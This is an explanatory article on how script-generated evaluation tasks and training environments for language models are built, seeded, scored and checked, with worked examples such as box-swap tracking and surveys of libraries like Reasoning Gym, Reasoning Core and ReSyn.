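# Programmatically generated evaluations and training environments: how narrow synthetic tasks are built and checked

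## What script-generated tests are and where they came from

In a script-generated test, a short computer program writes questions for an AI model, works out the answers and marks the model's replies. Researchers use such tests to measure one narrow skill at a time, mostly in language models (the systems behind chatbots) and in models that also read images. Developers use the same programs to train models. The usual technical name for the method is procedural generation. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as creating levels or environments with a rule-based algorithm instead of by hand. The word "levels" comes from video games, where the method was used earlier.

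A tiny example shows all the parts. Suppose a script keeps a table of which box holds a key, a coin and a ring. It picks a random move, prints a sentence about the move, updates the table, and repeats this a few times. Then it picks one object and asks where it is. One run might print:

> The key is in box 1, the coin is in box 2 and the ring is in box 3. Swap the contents of box 1 and box 3. Move the coin to box 3. Swap the contents of box 2 and box 3. Which box holds the key?

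The answer is box 2, and the script gets it by looking up the key in its table.

The script is a *generator*. The question it printed, together with the stored answer, is an *item*. The random moves depend on a starting number, the *seed*, so seed 41 gives the same story on every run and seed 42 gives a different one. A *task family* is all the items that one generator can produce. The *scorer* is the program that marks a model's reply, here by checking whether the reply names box 2.

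Many papers call the scorer a verifier, and papers on training often call a generator and its scorer together an environment. Writers use these terms loosely. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter piece for the research group Epoch AI, call the line between "environment" and "task" somewhat fuzzy.

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) uses almost exactly this test, in a 2023 version by Kim and Schuster. A text gives the contents of seven boxes and then lists one to twelve operations on them. The model has to state what each box holds at the end.

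### Three ways to make a test

A benchmark is a test that many models take under the same conditions so that people can compare their scores. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents a fixed benchmark as D = (X, Y, S), where X is the set of prompts, Y is the set of expected outputs, and S is a scoring function that compares a model's outputs with Y. Benchmarks differ in where X and Y come from. The source of Y matters most, because if an expected output is wrong, a correct reply is marked as a mistake.

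Traditionally, a person thinks of a question, works out a good answer and writes both down. Chen and colleagues give the example of HumanEval, a set of programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The question can be about anything people can judge, and neither of the other methods offers quite as much freedom, but the hundredth item takes about as much work as the first.

A language model can also write each item as text. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had several models write whole test suites from descriptions of a subject area, then had a panel of models answer the items to find the faulty ones. Skill at writing tests correlated only loosely with skill at answering them, with a rank correlation of about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. People often mix the methods. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative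 Specifications* (2026) describes how three coders built a benchmark of "what if" questions about data. They adapted 152 older questions into 181 new ones by hand, had GPT-4o generate 224 more, and then filtered the generated ones for validity. Such filtering is hard to avoid because, when a model writes both a question and its answer, the answer is only as reliable as the model, and checking one item gives little assurance about the next.

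With a script, somebody writes the rules once, and the program uses them to generate the items and calculate the answers. *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of generators for visual puzzles, gives a simple example. The program picks two angles of a triangle, say 55 and 70 degrees, and subtracts them from 180 to get the third, which is 55. It then draws the triangle with the third corner marked "x = ?". Because the program calculates the answer before it draws the picture, it never has to work out the answer from the picture. The box script likewise starts with the state of the boxes and generates sentences from it, and a model has to recover the state from those sentences.

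Some generators produce puzzles with many correct solutions, so checking against a single stored answer can reject a correct response. *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each question with a checking program, (Q, V), instead of the usual answer, (Q, A). In its Sudoku example, filling the grid can be hard, but checking a full one takes a few lines of code.

He et al. give two further advantages of scripts over model-written pairs. A simple program can generate virtually unlimited items, often with controllable difficulty, and one checking program can check them all. In the boxes task, seven boxes allow 21 different swaps at each step, so ten steps allow 21 to the tenth power, or nearly 17 trillion, stories without changing the objects or the wording. All of these stories exercise the same skill, though. He et al. criticize earlier hand-made collections for this kind of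 repetition, and they had a language model write hundreds of different generators to avoid it. Those scripts still belong with the third method, because the marks come from running code.

A computed answer can be wrong if the rules contain a mistake, but a person can correct the mistake once and regenerate every item.

### One scorer, two uses

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training changes. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

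If the model answers the box item four times with box 2, box 3, box 2 and box 1, the scorer gives 1, 0, 1 and 0. In the notation of He and colleagues, the reward for attempt i is r_i = V(a_i), where a_i is the attempt and V is the scorer. Training then adjusts the weights to make the text that led to "box 2" more likely and the text of the other two attempts less likely. This requires no examples of good reasoning. Some algorithms learn only from the contrast between attempts at the same item, so, as Barber and Denain explain, they learn nothing from an item that every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

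When a program marks the replies, researchers call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They use programs because human markers could hardly keep up with the number of replies. Yang and colleagues drew eight replies to every prompt and marked each one with code, and a training run uses thousands of prompts.

Benchmarks and training environments both need a scorer that gives each reply a number. A researcher can average these numbers to test a model or use them to update the model's weights. The same scorer code can do both. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026), a library of 50 generators, uses each scorer to develop the generator, check the data, evaluate models and supply rewards. Demand is now much higher for training. An employee of one company that builds such environments told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests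 for benchmarks by perhaps 10 to 20 times. That is one person's impression, and it covers hand-built environments as well as scripted ones.

### A short history, 2015 to 2025

Artificial toy problems are about as old as the study of neural networks, and no single paper founded the method of generating tests with scripts. The works below were steps toward present practice, and this section focuses mainly on the reasons their makers gave for building them.

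**bAbI (2015)** was a generator of short stories about people moving and carrying things, with questions in 20 task families. Weston, Bordes and colleagues introduced it in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). In reading tests such as school science exams, one question may require several abilities, so a wrong answer does not reveal which was missing. They chose to generate their tasks so that a pass or a failure would point to one particular skill, and compared them to the small tests that programmers write for single pieces of software. A simulated world in the style of a text adventure game, with commands such as "go", "get" and "drop", produced the stories, so the program could read the true answer from the state of the world. The drawback was a very small vocabulary of about 150 words. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) still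 named this as a possible obstacle to generalisation.

CLEVR (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is a set of 100,000 generated pictures of simple solid shapes, with almost a million questions about them. Johnson and colleagues generated the data to remove accidental hints that let models answer without looking at the picture. For example, people tend to ask what covers the ground in a photograph mostly when there is snow on it, so a model can guess "snow" from the question alone. *CLEVR* compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. The generator laid out each scene at random, ran each question as a small program on the list of objects to get the answer, and evened out how often each answer occurred. Johnson and colleagues then trained a model on the questions without the pictures. On questions about colour it scored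 close to 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing among eight colours. Even in a dataset this large, some questions repeated, and some 17,000 in the test portion also appeared in the training portion.

**Procgen** generates levels for 16 video games, and its makers chose generation to distinguish general skill from memory of particular levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained game-playing programs on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. In almost all cases, small training sets led to strong overfitting, meaning the programs played well on the known levels and much worse on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In a second experiment, the levels always came in the same order during training. The programs became competent on the first several levels, but randomizing the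 order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This is probably the clearest early evidence for using fresh test items, though it concerns small game-playing networks and not language models.

BIG-bench (2022) was a pool of more than 200 language tasks, only some of them scripted. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) divides its hardest 23 roughly into traditional language tasks and algorithmic ones, such as evaluating logical expressions. One of the algorithmic tasks, Tracking Shuffled Objects, closely resembles the box example. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it, several characters each hold one object and swap in pairs, and the model must then name what one of them holds. A script suits this task because it can make the problem longer by adding swaps and still keep track of who holds what. The pool's tasks probably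 weren't all created for the same reason, and records of how they were made are incomplete. *Principled Personas* (2025) describes the object swaps as synthetic but reports finding no information on how the pool's logic grid puzzles were made.

In 2025 the emphasis moved from tests to training. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that work through a problem at length before answering, had shown that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code could greatly improve reasoning. Such training needs many problems with checkable answers, which generators can supply. Several libraries appeared that year, including Reasoning Gym, with over 100 generators (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025); SynLogic, with logic games; and RLVE, with hundreds of environments that adapt their difficulty to the model, according to *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026). bAbI had already come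 with training data, and Procgen was built to train players as well as test them. But Weston, Johnson and their colleagues had wanted control over what a question measured, while the library builders of 2025 wanted volume as well.

### Validity and interest

Reviewing a generator includes checking *validity*: whether what the model is shown determines the reference answer, and whether the scorer marks replies correctly. A story with two coins in boxes, followed by "Which box holds the coin?", fails because "the coin" could mean either one. A scorer fails if it rejects "the second box" when the question never asked for a number. Johnson and colleagues encountered ambiguous questions in CLEVR and called them ill-posed. Their example asks for the colour of the cube to the right of the sphere when there are many cubes to its right.

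The other is *interest*, meaning whether reviewers would learn something worth knowing about a model from a valid task. In CLEVR, for example, if the scene contains only one cube, the same question still has a definite answer, but a model can find it without considering the sphere or doing any spatial reasoning. Johnson and colleagues called such questions degenerate and filtered them out as well. In the boxes test, when none of the operations touches a box, a model can get its contents right by copying the opening description, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* separates those cases from the ones that require tracking.

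Even after degenerate items are removed, a reviewer may accept that every item in a family requires tracking and still doubt that anyone needs another test of tracking. Two people can apply the definition of validity to the same item and expect to agree, but there is no agreed definition of what makes a test interesting. The survey by Chen and colleagues proposes six criteria for benchmarks that renew their items, which *SSP-Bench* (2026) lists as correctness, scalability, collision, stability of complexity, diversity and interpretability. None of these covers whether the result would be worth having. Sileo and colleagues distinguish validity from "training utility", meaning whether practice on a task improves a model's performance elsewhere. That differs from interest, because a task could improve performance elsewhere without a reviewer learning anything new from it, and a revealing test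 could be useless as practice.

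## How a generator works, from random seed to scored answer

Most generators draw a problem state at random, compute the answer from it, write the prompt, save a record of what they did, and later score the reply. The part that computes the answer is the *oracle*, and the part that turns the state into text or an image is the *renderer*. In the box example, the oracle looks up the key in the table, and the renderer prints the sentences.

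Two functions describe the whole arrangement:

> G(s, d) = (q, y, m)
>
> V(a, m) = a mark from 0 to 1

The generator G takes a seed s and *difficulty settings* d, such as the number of boxes, and returns a prompt q, a reference answer y and metadata m, the saved record of the problem, which includes a copy of y. V is the scorer, and a is the model's reply. The 50 generators of Sileo and colleagues share this kind of interface, as do the tasks in Reasoning Gym, where `create_dataset('leg_counting', size=10, seed=42)` returns ten questions about animals' legs. Stojanovski and colleagues show the first, which is about one sea slug and one deer. The stored answer is 4, and the metadata lists the animals. Adding `max_animals=20` to the call changes a difficulty setting.

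The scorer needs the metadata because y alone is sometimes not enough to score an answer. To score a solution to a Rubik's Cube, for example, a program needs the original scramble so that it can apply the model's moves and check whether the cube is solved.

### The box-swap script in full

This pseudocode generates a story with n objects in n boxes and k random swaps. Text after a # is a comment.

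```
generate(seed, n, k):
    rng     = random number generator started from seed
    objects = n different nouns that rng picks from a word list
    start   = objects in random order     # start[1] is in box 1
    boxes   = copy of start
    swaps   = empty list
    repeat k times:
        i, j = two different box numbers that rng picks
        exchange boxes[i] and boxes[j]
        add (i, j) to swaps
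    target   = one object that rng picks
    answer   = number of the box that now holds target
    prompt   = render(start, swaps, target)
    metadata = {seed, n, k, start, swaps, target, answer}
    return prompt, answer, metadata

score(reply, metadata):
    found = the number after the last "Answer:" in reply
    return 1 if found equals metadata.answer, otherwise 0
```

With n = 4 and k = 4, it could produce this item:

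> Box 1 holds the ring, box 2 the bell, box 3 the key and box 4 the coin. Swap the contents of boxes 2 and 3. Swap the contents of boxes 1 and 2. Swap the contents of boxes 3 and 4. Swap the contents of boxes 1 and 4. Which box holds the key? End your reply with "Answer:" and the number of the box.

The answer is 4. The key goes from box 3 to box 2 and then to box 1, stays there during the third swap, and ends in box 4.

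Even a script this short can generate items that require no tracking, because the swaps may never touch the target. A random swap touches any given object with probability 2/n, so all k swaps miss the target with probability (1 − 2/n)^k. With four swaps, that happens in about 6% of items with four boxes and 41% with ten. Raising n to make the test harder would therefore make a good part of it easier. The usual remedy is to count the swaps that touch the target and draw again if there are too few. Sileo and colleagues similarly control both the minimum and maximum depth of generated expressions in their grammar-based tasks.

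The seed fixes the item only while the code stays the same. If a programmer adds a random choice near the top of the script, every later choice shifts, and seed 42 gives a different story. Sileo and colleagues therefore save the generator's version and a fingerprint of its behaviour with the seed. Some scripts produce different output even when the code hasn't changed. In Python, a common cause is a loop over a set of words, because the set's order can differ between runs.

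Different seeds can also produce the same item. With three fixed objects and one swap, there are 6 starting orders, 3 swaps and 3 questions, which makes 54 items, so a thousand seeds must produce many repeats. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Real-Bench*, generated a test set of 1,000 visual puzzles from seeds not used for their training set, then compared fingerprints of the puzzles and images to remove any remaining overlap.

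### Where the answer comes from

The box script gets its answer with almost no extra work, because it carries out the swaps as it generates them. A generator for systems of equations or Sudokus can instead start from a solution and build a problem around it, or draw a problem at random and run an exact solver.

Sileo and colleagues build systems of linear equations by starting from the solution. If the solution is x = 3 and y = 5, adding twice the first equation to the second gives 2x + y = 11, and adding that to the first gives 3x + y = 14. The new pair has the same single solution, because subtraction reverses each step. The generator then deliberately alters some systems, either adding a contradictory equation, which makes the correct answer "No solution", or removing an equation, which makes it "Multiple solutions". One sample item gives X1 + 13 = 0 and X3 − 21 = 0 and asks for X2, which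 appears in neither equation.

Building backwards is cheap, and it works even where solving is slow. A script can multiply two large primes in an instant and ask for the factors, although no known method on an ordinary computer would find them quickly. But the script knows only that its own solution fits, and others may fit too. Consider this small Sudoku from Stojanovski and colleagues, where each row, column and two-by-two block must contain the numbers 1 to 4:

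```
4 _ _ _
_ 3 _ _
_ 1 3 _
_ _ _ _
```

These four clues determine the whole grid. If a generator had also blanked out the 1, the remaining clues would contain no 1 or 2. Swapping every 1 and 2 in the stored solution would then give a second valid solution, but a scorer that compared replies with the stored grid would reject it.

Wording can cause the same trouble. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes masking a value in a mathematical problem and making that value the new answer. The answer is known by construction, but the new text may allow several values or reveal the masked one. A language model therefore tries to solve each candidate, and it can also report that the answer is not unique or that the text reveals it. If the model returns an answer, a rule-based program compares it with the masked value, and the problem is kept only if the two match. This check presumably catches many bad problems,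 but it also discards any good problem that the model cannot solve.

An exact solver avoids some of this because it computes the answer from the problem itself. In Reasoning Core, as Sileo and colleagues describe it, an exact search finds the shortest plan for a planning task, a database program runs the query behind a question about a table, and a game program follows every line of play to the end to find the best move. Solvers can also report that a problem has no solution, or look for a second one. But they can be slow and need a good deal of maintenance. Sileo and colleagues mention solvers that time out, change behaviour between versions or fail on particular machines, and they ship software images with fixed versions to limit this.

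The two routes combine well, since a generator can plant a solution to make sure that one exists and a solver can then look for others. Liu and colleagues use a separate program to recompute each answer or check it against the puzzle's rules. The program also looks for alternatives when the task needs a single answer, and keeps all the acceptable answers when there can be several.

The simplest way to handle a problem with several solutions is to discard it. One task in Reasoning Core removes a line from a computer-checkable proof and offers candidate replacements, and the generator keeps the item only if exactly one candidate completes the proof. Another way is to ask only for something that all the solutions share. In a grid-world task, for example, the clues need not determine every object's position, as long as they determine the one quantity in the question.

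A tie-break rule can also single out one solution, such as the shortest, or the first in alphabetical order among equally short ones. Number sequences need such a rule because infinitely many formulas fit any finite list. Most people would continue 8, 14, 20, 26 with 32, but there are also formulas that fit these four numbers and give a different fifth. Sileo and colleagues limit their sequences to a small language of formulas, search it for the simplest one that fits, and keep only sequences for which a single formula is simplest. The script then has one correct answer, but a model can only follow the convention if the prompt states it.

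The last option is to leave all the solutions in place and write a scorer that can recognise any of them.

### What the scorer accepts

The box script uses exact match, which compares the number in the reply with the stored number. This is fast and easy to inspect for short answers in a fixed format. But it rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, and it can wrongly accept other replies, depending on how it finds the answer in the text. If the scorer looked for the number 4 anywhere in the reply, "It could be box 1, 2, 3 or 4" would pass. Reading only what follows the last "Answer:" prevents most of these errors. Exact match can't distinguish a lucky guess from a worked-out answer, however it is implemented.

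Problems with many solutions need a different kind of scorer. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 10 and the target is 25, both 10 × 3 − 5 and 5 × (2 + 3) are correct. The scorer therefore evaluates the submitted expression and checks that it equals the target and uses each number at most once.

Sileo and colleagues score answers this way, by meaning, throughout Reasoning Core. Their scorers ignore the order of items in a set and treat two formulas as equal if they differ only in variable names. They also execute plans, compile proofs and run programs on test cases. An item from the 2025 version of the library shows why executing a plan helps. The goal is to apply the only possible action to two objects. The stored answer begins with the second object, but either order works, and a scorer that runs the plan accepts both.

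Each of these checks covers only what the programmer put into it. A scorer that executes a plan without counting its steps will accept a long plan even if the prompt asked for the shortest. A program can pass every test case and still fail on other inputs. Compiling a proof is among the strictest checks, but it establishes only the formal statement that the compiler received, and if the generator translated the English badly, a valid proof may prove the wrong statement. Wrong rejections come mostly from the surrounding software, for example when a solver times out on a correct but unusual answer. Sileo and colleagues record such failures separately from wrong answers and give no credit when the check itself fails.

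Scorers can also give partial credit. A Countdown scorer in PyTorch gives 1.0 for a valid expression that reaches the target, 0.1 for a wrong expression in a correctly marked answer field, and 0 otherwise. Stojanovski and colleagues give 1.0 for a correct answer and add 0.2 for correct formatting. The small bonus gives a model something to learn from before it can solve the problem, but it can make average scores ambiguous. On the Countdown scale, a model that always formats its answer properly and never solves anything averages 0.1, the same as a model that solves one problem in ten and leaves out the answer field in the other nine. Stojanovski and colleagues leave the format bonus out of their test scores and count it only in training.

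Other forms of partial credit reward the answer itself. In one task in the 2025 version of Reasoning Core, the model must write a search pattern that matches some of the given strings and not others. A reply that listed all the strings to be matched, joined by "or", would sort every example correctly without finding what they have in common. The scorer therefore deducts marks for length, but only if the pattern sorts all the examples correctly. This discourages listing, but a short pattern that fits the examples still gets a high mark, even if it doesn't resemble the one the generator used.

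### Design rules in Reasoning Gym and Reasoning Core

Stojanovski and colleagues built Reasoning Gym on three principles. A program must be able to mark every task without human judgement. Tasks should have large solution spaces, so that a general strategy works better than memorising or exploiting the scorer. Parameters should control the difficulty. The second principle is the hardest to keep. The library includes yes-or-no tasks, such as whether one string can be turned into another by consistently replacing its letters, and random guessing gets about half of these right. The box script has a milder form of this weakness, because its four boxes allow only four possible answers.

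They sort the parameters into three kinds:

| Kind | Purpose | Examples in Reasoning Gym | In the box script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Makes items harder or easier | Nodes in a graph, length of words | Number of boxes and swaps |
| Structural | Changes basic properties of the problem | Dimensions, types of constraint, depth of proof | Swaps only, or single moves as well |
| Stylistic | Changes the presentation and should leave difficulty alone | Variable names, number formats, framing | Which nouns fill the boxes |

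The distinctions between structural, difficulty and stylistic parameters are partly a matter of convention. Reasoning Gym lists proof depth as structural, while Sileo and colleagues use it to set difficulty. The claim that a stylistic parameter doesn't affect difficulty is also an assumption until someone tests it.

A difficulty setting can also change what a task tests. In the Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, and the model has to work out a later state. Stojanovski and colleagues use a 10 by 10 grid and one step for the easy setting, and a 50 by 50 grid and two steps for the hard one. The hard grid has 2,500 cells instead of 100, so a model could fail by losing its place in the grid as easily as by misapplying the rules.

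Reasoning Core gives each generator a single difficulty level, which a function converts into the task's settings. In the 2025 version, the level can be a fraction, and the generator randomly rounds any setting that must be a whole number up or down. If the level called for 2.3 swaps, 70% of items would have two swaps and 30% would have three. This lets a developer raise the difficulty gradually, rather than in the jumps that fixed presets would cause.

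Sileo and colleagues add a rule about *canonical answers*. They designed the library mainly for training in which a model learns to reproduce a stored answer word for word. If the answer is the set {cat, dog, owl} and the stored order is random, training penalises the model for beginning with "owl" when the file begins with "cat". The generator therefore always writes the set in alphabetical order, and it keeps answers short. The scorer still accepts any order. Separating the stored answer from the scoring rule seems sensible even for a plain test, because a fixed reference makes items easy to compare and a flexible scorer doesn't penalise harmless differences.

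Another rule is to sample how a task works, as well as the particular problem. Many planning tests use Blocksworld, in which a robot arm stacks blocks, and vary only the starting piles and the goal. Reasoning Core also samples the actions, with their conditions and effects. It samples the rules in its game tasks and the grammar in its grammar tasks. In the box script, a new seed gives new swaps, but a swap always works the same way.

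In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction for agents, which are models that act step by step and observe the results. They define an environment by its states, available actions, rules of change, observations and feedback signals. A task is a goal within that environment, with constraints, a starting point and a check for success. They call adding new goals under the same rules "task scaling" and adding new rules "environment scaling". Two environments with different code count as the same if no way of acting in them would reveal a difference. By this standard, the box script could produce trillions of tasks and still be one environment. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need many environments to become general, though their position paper sets out the case more than it tests it. For a narrow test, a researcher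 may prefer fixed rules because they make a wrong answer easier to interpret. In the planning items, whose rules are invented, actions and facts have names like action_0 and fluent_0, which keeps a model from relying on what it remembers about blocks but makes the text somewhat harder to decode.

Sileo and colleagues also keep the problem separate from its rendering. The metadata holds the problem as structured data, and the prompt is one way of writing it out. Their table generator can print the same table in several formats, and their graph generator can describe the same graph in different styles. Liu and colleagues do the same for visual puzzles, with one group of parameters for a puzzle's layout and rules and another for its appearance. They put the rules in the text and each puzzle's facts in the image, so a model needs the image to answer.

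### Changing only the renderer

If the problem and its rendering are separate, it should be possible to replace the renderer without changing anything else. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) did this for 94 of Reasoning Gym's tasks in 14 languages, including English. It first moved the English sentences from the program code into template files, so that adding a language to a task means adding a file. The same seed then gives the same problem in every language, and the translation work grows with the number of templates, not the number of items generated from them.

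The language model Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and revised the translations. In ten of the languages, two native speakers then rated them. The speakers saw three finished items per task but no templates, because judging a template can require reading the code around it. Native speakers did not rate the Bengali, Telugu or Swahili translations.

Many tasks were easy to translate. A question about the greatest common divisor of 688 and 716, for example, has the same answer, 4, in German. But some generators relied on English in ways nobody had needed to notice. The leg-counting script makes plurals by adding an "s", which fails even in English, where one of its sample items mentions "2 sheeps". Dobler and colleagues changed "3 tigers" to "tiger: 3" to avoid plurals. They reworded 14 tasks to avoid problems like this.

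One of those changes shows how a new rendering can alter what a task tests. In the syllogism task, a model judges whether a conclusion follows from statements such as "All A are B". Quantifiers and noun endings have to agree in many languages, so Dobler and colleagues replaced the sentences with mathematical notation, such as ∀x ∈ A: x ∈ B. The logic and the answers are the same, but the task now tests whether a model can reason from symbols rather than from ordinary sentences.

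The scorer also changed sometimes, because when the answer is a word, the reference answer has to match the language, so "True" becomes "Vero" in Italian. Some models reasoned in English and reached the right answer, but the scorer marked them wrong for writing "green" where the German version expected "grün". This is fair if the test is meant to include answering in German, but if it is meant to measure reasoning alone, the scorer has rejected a correct answer, and part of any gap between the English and German scores comes from such rejections.

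Dobler and colleagues left ten of the original 104 tasks in English. Some depend on English vocabulary, such as word ladders, which turn one word into another by changing a letter at a time. Others would have taken too much work to translate, such as a logic puzzle with very many separate phrases. Another six tasks have translated instructions but English material. In the Spanish version of one, for example, the model must spell "palpation" backwards.

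The date tasks stayed in English for a different reason. In one item, the task is to count the days from 05/12/2013 to 06/12/2013. The stored answer is 31, which is right if the month comes first, as in the United States, but a reader who puts the day first gets 1. The item was already ambiguous in English, since British readers also put the day first.

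## Producing many generators: from a named capability to a large task set

A single script covers one narrow skill, so testing anything broader takes many scripts. Reasoning Gym has over 100, and TRON, the visual collection by Yang and colleagues, has 520. Developers usually start with a named capability. They break it into narrow skills, list task ideas for each and write one script per idea. They then run every script on a batch of seeds, discard the scripts that crash or produce bad items, and pass the rest to reviewers.

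### One capability, five scripts

"Tracking changing information" is too vague to program, since it could mean following a chess game or a long conversation. One way to split it is by the kind of change:

| Script | Sample item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | Ana has the red card, Ben the blue and Cy the green. Ana and Cy swap cards. Cy and Ben swap cards. Who has the red card? | Ben |
| Running count | A dial numbered 0 to 9 points to 7. Turn it forward 5, back 4 and forward 6. Where does it point? | 4 |
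| Overwriting | The choir meets in room 4 and the band in room 9. The choir moves to room 2. The band moves to room 4. The choir moves to room 7. Where does the choir meet? | Room 7 |
| Adding and removing | A box holds a cup. Put in a pen and a key. Take out the cup. Put in a nail. Take out the pen. What is in the box? | Key and nail |
| Rule-driven change | Five lamps in a row are off, on, off, off, on. At each step, a lamp comes on if exactly one of its neighbours was on, and otherwise goes off. Which lamps are on after one step? | 1, 3 and 4 |

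These tasks make different demands on a model. To find the red card, a model has to follow it through every swap that moves it. The dial is easier because the order of the turns doesn't matter, so a model can add them up at the end. For the choir, only the last sentence about it counts, so a model can search backwards and ignore the rest. For the box, a model has to handle removals as well as additions, and *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) analyses how models carry out each operation. The lamps all change at once, so a model that updates lamp 1 and then uses its new state to work out lamp 2 gets the wrong answer. *Grid-Bench* (2026) uses explicit rules of this kind and varies the spatial layout they act on.

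If a model scored 90% on the rooms and 40% on the cards, a single score for "tracking" would hide the difference. But the scripts also differ in wording and answer format, which could explain part of the gap. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by deriving all the versions from one story. Suppose x is 3 and y is 8, and the first version swaps them. A second version adds 5 to each and wraps around after 9, which also leaves x at 8 and y at 3. A third sets x to 8 and y to 3. The fourth sets each variable to its starting value, so nothing changes. Every version has the same number of steps and is written in six text formats, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording.

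A first run of the scripts usually reveals simple mistakes. The room script might move the choir to the room it is already in, or the box script might take out a cup that isn't there. The developer fixes these mistakes before the items go to reviewers.

### When a language model writes the scripts

One person can easily write five generator scripts, but several hundred would take a long time, so some developers have a language model write them. A single wrong line can spoil every item a script generates, and perhaps nobody has read that line. Much of the pipeline therefore consists of filters to catch such errors.

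ReSyn, the pipeline He and colleagues published in February 2026, has five stages. The language model throughout is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024.

1. The model sees one problem from each subtask of two existing benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and KOR-Bench, and proposes topics of one or two words, such as "truth table". He and colleagues add topics from computer science, such as "graph coloring", and remove any that a program couldn't mark. About 100 remain.
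2. For each topic, the model invents a task and writes it in Python, eight separate times. Every script has to include a difficulty setting, a renderer and a scorer.
3. The model judges the scripts, starting with the code. A script must either check replies without a stored answer or pose a problem that is easy for a computer and hard by hand. The model then reads sample questions and looks for missing information and loopholes. A script that fails goes back for revision with a list of its faults, and a second failure eliminates it.
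4. Each surviving script generates a fixed number of items at five difficulty levels, with no further calls to the model.
5. The model tries to solve the items. If its success rate doesn't fall significantly as the level rises, the script goes. This removes tasks that the model always solves and tasks that it never solves.

About 800 attempts produced 418 usable environments, which in turn generated 16,000 training items. One environment prints a square grid of costs and asks for the cheapest route from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. At the easiest level, an item could look like this:

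```
1 6 2
3 1 8
7 2 4
```

The answer is 11, reached by going down, right, down and right. The script's scorer finds the lowest path total with a standard algorithm and compares it with the reply. The difficulty level sets the size of the grid.

The fifth stage checks difficulty but provides little evidence of correctness. If a scorer accepted only a wrong answer on a tenth of the items at every level, the success rate would still fall as the level rose, so the script would stay in the set.

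He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on these items. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 65.9% to 75.2%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. The GSM8K result is probably the better evidence, because many of the topics were inspired by BIG-Bench Hard problems. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a much harder successor, the model's score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, a modest result given that always choosing each task's most common answer scores 13.1%.

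They also varied the source of the reward. The trained model scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard with model-written scorers, 74.9% when the model wrote code to compute a reference answer, and 68.8% when it worked out the reference answer in ordinary text. Running code seems to account for nearly all of the scorers' advantage over text-derived answers, and it mattered little whether the code checked the reply or computed the answer. On the harder benchmark, though, the three versions scored within half a point of each other.

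A language model can also supply only the content, such as names, web pages or stories, while code fixes the rules. Zhang and colleagues describe environments built this way. The added text makes the items less monotonous, but somebody has to make sure that it doesn't contradict the rules.

### Calling a model for every task

Some tasks don't fit a template well because each needs its own files and tests. In a terminal, where people type commands to a computer, one task might be to summarise server logs and another to repair a configuration file. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model write every task separately. They call this procedural generation, but the individual tasks don't have scripts that could generate a second item.

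Their pipeline has four stages. It first picks a category, a complexity level and a scenario at random, and a model writes a matching request along with a hidden record of the exact file contents and expected results. The model then writes the definition of a container, which is an isolated system holding the necessary files, and tests that check the setup. If those tests fail, the pipeline returns the errors to the model, which tries again for up to three rounds. Next, the model writes tests for the finished job, which must fail before anyone has done the work. Finally, OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt passes.

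This last stage discards about half of the candidates and leaves 3,255 tasks. It also limits how hard the set can be, because it discards sound tasks that o3 can't solve along with the broken ones. A successful attempt proves only that the tests can be passed, so a task stays in the set even if its tests check less than the request requires.

Training on the tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B from 10.7% to 53.3% on held-out tasks from the same pipeline. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has human-written tasks, it rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. The best of the three models that Gandhi and colleagues trained reached 6.7% there, or about six of the 89 tasks.

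*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) starts each office-work task with a blueprint that sets out a valid way to solve it, the data it requires and the criteria for success, much like building a system of equations from its solution. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin argue against writing the task first. They say that when a model writes a task in one go, the difficulty often lies only in convoluted phrasing, and models of similar ability solve it anyway. Such a task also has no planned solution, so finding the right answer afterwards means either paying experts or trusting a language model's judgement.

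In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether the company's Asia-Pacific suppliers are performing well enough this quarter. The blueprint had already set out the steps, which were to filter a delivery log by region, product group and quarter, calculate the share of deliveries that arrived on time, and compare it with a threshold in a policy table. The pipeline then built both tables and added traps, including a second threshold of 85% that applies to a different measure, and a log that shows only 50 rows at a time when 96 are relevant. AutoGym computed the answer by running the planned steps on the finished tables, in case the tables differed from the plan. It found that 78 of 96 deliveries were on time, or 81.25%, which is below the 90% threshold.

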